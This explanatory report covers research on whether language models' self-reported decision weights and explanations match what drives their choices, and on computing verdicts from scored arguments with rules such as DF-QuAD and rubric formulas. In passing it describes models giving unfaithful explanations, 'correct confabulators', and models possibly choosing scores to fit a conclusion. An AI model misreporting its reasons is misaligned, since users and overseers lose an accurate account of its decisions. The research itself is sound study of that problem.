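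Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this for much simpler reports. They fine-tuned models to report internal numbers, such as the activation of one neuron at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated well with the true values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote a value while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match. For numbers in the later layers, and at words some distance before the question, they were no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the number from other signals that usually accompany it.

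The researchers largely fixed this by also overwriting the values during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new values. The reports then followed the changes much better. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text for a model trained on English. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that weren't included in the training.

A developer can't yet apply the same fix to a tally. One neuron's activation is a single number in a known place, but the weight a model gives to privacy may depend on many parts of the network, so nobody can simply overwrite it. Still, the result is a reason not to rely only on training with accurate reports, since a model can learn to give the right answers without reading the quantity they describe.

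### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for the link between reports and choices. They require a self-report to be both accurate and grounded. They call accuracy "faithfulness" and measure it as the correlation between reported and revealed weights. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Grounding is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness, and behaviour alone can't establish it.

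The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 characters on openly available Qwen3 models. They trained only on choices, using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. All the models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest reported its new preferences accurately. The weights reported by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with the weights revealed by their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

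The largest model learned to report much later than it learned to choose. They saved versions of it during training and compared two of them:

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the revealed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The late version had never seen an example of a report, so training on choices alone can produce good reports. It doesn't do so reliably, because Gemma-4-31B reported accurately after some training runs and poorly after others, even when its choices were good in both. The delay in Qwen3-32B largely disappeared when the researchers let it reason before answering, though they tried this on only one training run.

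To find where the preferences were stored, the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers of the 64-layer network. The late version's choices and reports responded to the removal five or six layers earlier than the early version's. The researchers suggest that preferences have to be stored early enough for the model to use them in its existing process for putting things into words.

A second experiment supports this idea. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports than training all of them. Training only the later layers did not, so the smaller number of trained parameters can't explain the improvement. Developers might therefore make reports more accurate partly by controlling where a model stores what it learns.

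The test for grounding used 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the choices of the same new character, one starting from the early version and the other from the late version. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well, but the early-version model reported its weights poorly (a correlation below 0.3) and the late-version model reported them very accurately (above 0.9).

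For each model, they estimated how much every component of the new adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. They then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to the reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to the choices peaked at layer 49.

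Those contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested the components directly. They ranked the adapter's components by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a reported weight can have the same cause as the choice it describes. If the report and the choice both depend on the same stored preferences, changing those preferences should change both. This evidence doesn't settle Singh and colleagues' objection, because the model could base its reports on stored preferences without monitoring its decisions as it makes them.

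Every accurate model started from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so some other difference between the versions could explain the similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 100 characters within the early version, which reported some characters' weights more accurately than others. Similarity and accuracy were also weakly correlated there (0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.38).

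The method also can't show whether an individual model's reports are trustworthy, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and the researchers suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right weights through an ungrounded process. The method has been tested only on simple preferences over five attributes that combine additively, and nobody knows whether it would work on a model making a decision about something like a hospital merger.

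### Training explanations to depend on the same words

When the true weights are unknown, a developer can train a model to give explanations that match an estimate of what influenced its answer. Admoni and colleagues built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a large collection of decisions and explanations, partly for this purpose.

The model answers a multiple-choice question and then writes five explanations of its answer. An attribution method then estimates each prompt word's contribution to the answer and to each explanation. One such method, LIME, hides different combinations of words 500 times and fits a linear formula to the changes in the text's probability. The researchers then rank the words by contribution and compare the two rankings:

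ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

The researchers pair the explanation that has the highest ρ with the one that has the lowest, then use direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the first. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average ρ from 0.18 to 0.11 on a set of common-sense questions, so the contrast with bad explanations seems essential.

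With the contrast, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Admoni and colleagues report these as gains of 13% and 57%, which sound larger because the starting values were low. Accuracy on the questions changed by at most 1.5%. Gains were similar on question sets the models had not trained on. But Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, hardly improved. The ρ for its worst explanations rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

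Choosing the best of several explanations worked better than training. Before training, the best of Llama-3.1-8B's five explanations had an average ρ of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. A developer could choose explanations this way, but would have to run the attribution method on each one.

A higher ρ still doesn't show that an explanation matches the process behind the answer. The gains did not carry over from one attribution method to another. On nearly 11,000 questions, LIME and a method based on the model's internal gradients picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among five. A developer who trains on one method's ranking is therefore using a standard that the other method doesn't support.

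Another limitation is that the score measures only which words in the prompt led the model to write an explanation, not whether the explanation is true. The sentence "privacy played no part in this decision" depends heavily on the word "privacy" in the prompt, so it could score well in exactly the cases where privacy decided the answer and the sentence is false. A tally could likewise depend on all the right words and still give privacy a weight of 0.15 when the weight inferred from the model's choices is 0.52.

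## What is gained by computing the verdict from the tally?

A model that reports its weights more accurately may still ignore them when it decides. A user can avoid this by having the model only list and score the factors, and having a short program apply a rule the user declared beforehand. If the clinic decides on its scheduling software this way, the program adds up the weighted scores, gets −0.8 and returns "reject". The program uses no other input, so the tally produced the verdict as well as supporting it.

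The clinic can also contest an entry. Suppose the model scored privacy at −8 on the assumption that the supplier stores patient records abroad, but the clinic knows that the supplier has since moved them. The clinic changes the score to −2, the total rises to +0.1, and the verdict becomes "adopt". A user who raised the same objection in a chat couldn't be sure of the result. The model's reply might include the correction but repeat the verdict, or it might change three other scores as well.

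### Argumentative language models

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind that checks factual claims in three steps.

The model first writes one argument for the claim and one against it, unless it finds no valid argument for a side. In a larger version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two, making six in total. The model then rates how compelling each argument is from 0% to 100%, in separate prompts, and each rating becomes a strength between 0 and 1. A program combines the strengths and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

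The program uses a rule called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ on each side:

F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

F is 0 for a side with no arguments. The claim has a starting value b, which the stronger side moves towards 1 or 0:

- If the pros are stronger: result = b + (1 − b)(F_pro − F_con)
- If the cons are stronger: result = b − b(F_con − F_pro)

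If the two sides are equal, the result is b. In the larger version, the program applies the same rule to each of the first two arguments before applying it to the claim.

In one test, the model Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because of a con with a strength of 0.9. The con rested on a fallacy, and lowering its strength to 0.5 reversed the verdict. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening a pro can never lower the result, and strengthening a con can never raise it. But if one pro has a strength of 1, F is already 1 for that side, so correcting the strengths of the other pros has no effect.

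### Addition and DF-QuAD can disagree

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two pros with a strength of 0.4 each and one con with a strength of 0.7. Addition favours the claim by 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. DF-QuAD goes the other way:

- Pros: 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64
- Con: 0.7
- Result: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.64) = 0.47

The right rule for combining the numbers depends on what they mean. If they stand for money, two savings of $4,000 outweigh a cost of $7,000. But if each pro has an independent 40% chance of proving the claim, the chance that at least one does is 64%, not the 80% that adding them would give. DF-QuAD also reduces double counting when two pros largely overlap.

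DF-QuAD generally gives more influence to one strong argument than to several weak ones. A single pro with a strength of 1 outweighs three cons with a strength of 0.5 each, because the cons combine to only 0.875. Addition would favour the cons by 0.5. Quadratic energy, a rule Nico Potyka proposed in 2018, subtracts the sum of the cons from the sum of the pros before it adjusts the starting value. It therefore gives the same verdict as addition in the first example, with a result of about 0.505.

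A user should therefore fix the rule, the scale and the threshold in advance. The clinic's verdict happens to stay the same under a different rule, DF-QuAD. If each product in the clinic's tally is divided by 10 to give a strength, DF-QuAD returns about 0.48, which is still a rejection.

### Accuracy compared with direct answers

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, another needs several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. They also tried GPT-4o on the medical claims. The first column averages the accuracy of the seven models over the three sets:

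| Method | Seven models | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.4% | 85% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 65.7% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 68.1% | 85% |
| Two arguments, starting value 0.5 | 60.4% | 74% |
| Six arguments, starting value 0.5 | 61.6% | 76% |
| Two arguments, starting from the model's confidence | 66.0% | 83% |
| Six arguments, starting from the model's confidence | 65.4% | 80% |

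The researchers conclude that the method performs about as well as chain of thought, but it does so only when the calculation starts from the model's own confidence in the claim. That confidence is close to a direct verdict given without reasons. On average, it was nearly as accurate alone as with the arguments added. It can also dominate the result. If that confidence is 0.9, the cons have to lead the pros by more than 0.44 before the program rejects the claim.

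With a neutral starting value, the verdict depends only on the arguments, and accuracy drops by about 5 points. A user who wanted to be able to challenge every part of the verdict would have had to accept that drop with these models, which all date from 2023 and 2024. The test also used claims that are either true or false, so it doesn't measure how well the method handles a decision like the clinic's, where reasonable people could weigh the factors differently.

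### Learning the scores

Better scores might recover the lost accuracy. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) fixed the starting value at 0.5 and trained a separate model to score the arguments. They also added a third verdict, "uncertain", for results between 1/3 and 2/3. A result of 1/3 or less means false, and 2/3 or more means true.

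During training, the model scores arguments about a claim whose correct label is known, and DF-QuAD turns the scores into a result. The error is the squared distance between the result and a target of 1 for true, 0 for false or 0.5 for uncertain. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the error, based on how much each score contributed to it.

The main tests used Qwen3-8B, with one set of 750 claims split evenly between the three labels and another of 1,746 claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The figures for the second set average the accuracy on the three labels, so guessing would score about 33% on both:

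| Method | Even set | Fact-checked set |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Arguments, all with a strength of 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, untrained model's scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, learned scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, learned scores with extra training | 58.4% | 46.6% |

When every argument has the same strength, the verdict depends only on how many arguments each side has. The untrained model's scores hardly improved on this simple count. The learned scores did much better and made the computed verdicts as good as direct answers. On the even set, the computed verdicts' lead over the trained direct answers is within the margin of error.

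But the scores that gave the most accurate verdicts on that set were worse assessments of the arguments than the untrained model's scores. The researchers had GPT-5 write sets of arguments in descending order of quality and checked whether the scores followed that order. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the untrained model's scores and 0.71 for the learned ones. Extra training on such rankings and on paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the even set fell to 58.4%. This matters to anyone who wants to contest a score, because a user can't argue about whether 0.7 is too high for an argument if 0.7 is just the number that gave the right total in training.

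The choice of rule also mattered. When Freedman and colleagues retrained the last model in the table with quadratic energy, its accuracy on the even set rose from 58.4% to 68.0%. Another version of the scoring model lost 2 points from the same change, so neither rule was better in every case.

### Removing an argument and recomputing

With a computed verdict, anyone can find out exactly how much an argument mattered by deleting it and running the program again. In the example with two pros and a con, deleting one pro lowers the result from 0.47 to 0.35, and deleting the con instead raises it to 0.82.

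*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to analyse discussions between several copies of a model. Each copy proposes an answer, and the copies argue for and against the proposals. Another copy scores the arguments, and the program picks the answer with the highest result. The system also discards arguments that nearly repeat earlier ones, because repetition pushes a side's combined strength towards 1 and makes deleting any one argument look unimportant.

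Jin and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-4o-mini on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. On four sets, the system with DF-QuAD beat a single copy, whether that copy was asked once or three times with a majority vote. It tied on one set and lost on two. On six of the seven sets, the calculation changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, compared with choosing the answer that scored highest before the arguments were taken into account.

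### Grading one criterion at a time

Rubric grading can use the same division of labour. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that judges each criterion in a separate call and combines the verdicts in code:

grade = (sum of weight × verdict) / (sum of the positive weights)

A verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, or a value in between for criteria with several levels. Criteria with negative weights are penalties, and the program limits the grade to between 0 and 1. For example, an answer that meets a criterion with a weight of 10, misses one with a weight of 5 and incurs a penalty of 6 gets (10 − 6) / 15, or 0.27. The judge can also reply that it can't assess a criterion, so the user has to decide in advance whether to skip such a criterion or count it as a failure. That decision is part of the rule, just as the weights are.

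An additive formula can describe human marking very well. Rao and Callison-Burch took 1,240 answers to university chemistry questions that teaching assistants had marked against checklists, and estimated the weight of each checklist item by regression. Most of the weights were close to whole numbers. The checklist explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three of the four questions.

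The individual verdicts were less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants on 78.0% of them, or 80.7% when the prompt included five marked examples. If errors were independent, a judge with 80.7% accuracy would get all six items on a checklist right for only about 28% of answers. The program would add up the verdicts accurately but would not correct the wrong ones.

Changing the judge can also change the grade, even when the formula and weights stay the same. On a rubric for research reports, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts.

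Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. The LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, whereas about half would have matched if the errors were independent. The main findings were the same whether the LLM judges scored the criteria separately or together. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce a halo effect, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every judge makes.

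### Setting the weights

Equal weights are the usual default, and they can give absurd results. Suppose a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" gives equal weight to a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing gets 2/3, while "Paris" alone gets 1/3. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, and another in which three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation three times.

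Their method asks a model which of two criteria is more important, for every pair and in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number such as 3. Otherwise the two criteria count as equal. The program then calculates the weights that best fit all the comparisons, and asks the model to reconsider if the comparisons contradict one another too much. Suppose the model judges giving the correct answer more important than each of two other criteria, and judges those two equal. With α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Paris" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and "Paris" ties with the other answer.

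Yang and colleagues compared the method with equal weights and with weights that GPT-4.1 stated directly. They used six sets of paired responses where the better response was known, and every method received the same verdicts on the criteria:

| Set | Equal weights | Weights stated directly | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
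| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Asking the model for weights directly was hardly better than weighting every criterion equally, and was worse on two sets. Using comparisons instead gained between 1.3 and 4.2 points over equal weights. The researchers chose α separately for each set, which may inflate those figures slightly, but on average over the four sets they checked, every value of α from 2 upwards beat the best rival method. The results show which weights lead to the preferred response, but not whether those weights match the ones a model uses when it chooses for itself.

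The method also fixes the weights before anyone scores a response, so nobody can adjust them to favour a particular one. The clinic could do the same for its four factors with twelve short questions. It should probably answer them itself rather than have a model do it, because the weights should represent the clinic's own priorities, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model may not know enough to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare.

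### Where the scores come from

Freedman and colleagues (2026) claim only "procedural faithfulness" for computed verdicts, meaning that the verdict follows from the arguments, scores, thresholds and rule, though the arguments may be incomplete or wrong. A reader can use the program to trace how −8 for privacy affected the total, but not to learn why the model wrote −8. Asking the model for a reason would raise all the earlier doubts about explanations again.

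One response is to compute the scores too. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (Vasileiou and Derendiaeva, 2026) applies DF-QuAD to disaster policy documents and scores each argument by averaging five measures. On one measure, an argument gets 1.0 if it contradicts no other argument, 0.7 if it contradicts one and 0.3 if it contradicts more. An expert can edit any score and recompute the result. These scores are easier to trace, but a model still counts the contradictions, and a weak argument that contradicts nothing would still get 1.0 on that measure.

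The model may also have chosen the scores to fit a conclusion, which is easier if it knows the rule. It has less opportunity to do this if each factor is scored in a separate call that doesn't mention the weights or the threshold. Separate calls don't remove influences that the tally doesn't list. In the hiring example, a program would turn Daniel's −0.4 into a rejection and Danielle's +1.2 into an interview.

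The computed verdict may also differ from the one the model would give if asked directly. Freedman and Toni's figures imply that their score-based judge's most common choice differed from the model's most common direct choice on at least 13% of problems. Forecasting the model's own choice is therefore a separate task. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) attempted it in *Latent Debate* by applying an argumentation rule to a model's internal activations, and their forecasts matched up to 97% of one model's true-or-false answers.

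### When to use the computed verdict

Computing the verdict from the tally is better when the user can state and defend the rule, when similar cases need the same treatment, or when someone affected by the decision must be able to challenge it. Examples are a clinic that screens forty products a year and an employer that has to justify its shortlist. The scores should also be ones a person can check against facts, such as a product's price or the hours it saves.

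The case for computing the verdict from the tally is weaker when nobody can say how the factors combine. If a drug is dangerous only in combination with another, adding up separate scores will miss the risk. If the user wants to know whether a factual claim is true, the accuracy figures give no reason to prefer the calculation to a direct answer.

The user can get both verdicts by asking for the direct one in a separate conversation, and treat a disagreement as a reason to look again. Disagreement matters less when the margin is small or the range test doesn't settle the case. If the clinic's total were −4 and the model still recommended adoption, the clinic should find out why. The recommendation may reflect a fact missing from the list, such as that the current supplier is about to close, in which case the clinic should add that factor and recompute. If no new fact turns up and the scores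 stand, the clinic has a declared reason only for the computed verdict.

A pattern of disagreements can reveal a fault in the rule. If the model keeps rejecting products with terrible privacy scores that the program accepts, the clinic may decide it wants a veto after all. It should then write the veto into the rule and apply it to every product, including those it has already approved.

The system that Jin and colleagues built handles disagreement automatically. A separate judge, which isn't given the scores, also picks an answer. If its answer differs from the program's and it is confident enough, the system looks for an argument whose removal would change the program's answer to the judge's, and may delete it. With DF-QuAD, this procedure changed the number of correct answers by no more than two on any of the seven sets. Deleting an argument also edits the tally to fit a verdict, which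 computing the verdict was supposed to prevent. The clinic would do better to keep both verdicts on record and have a person decide between them.
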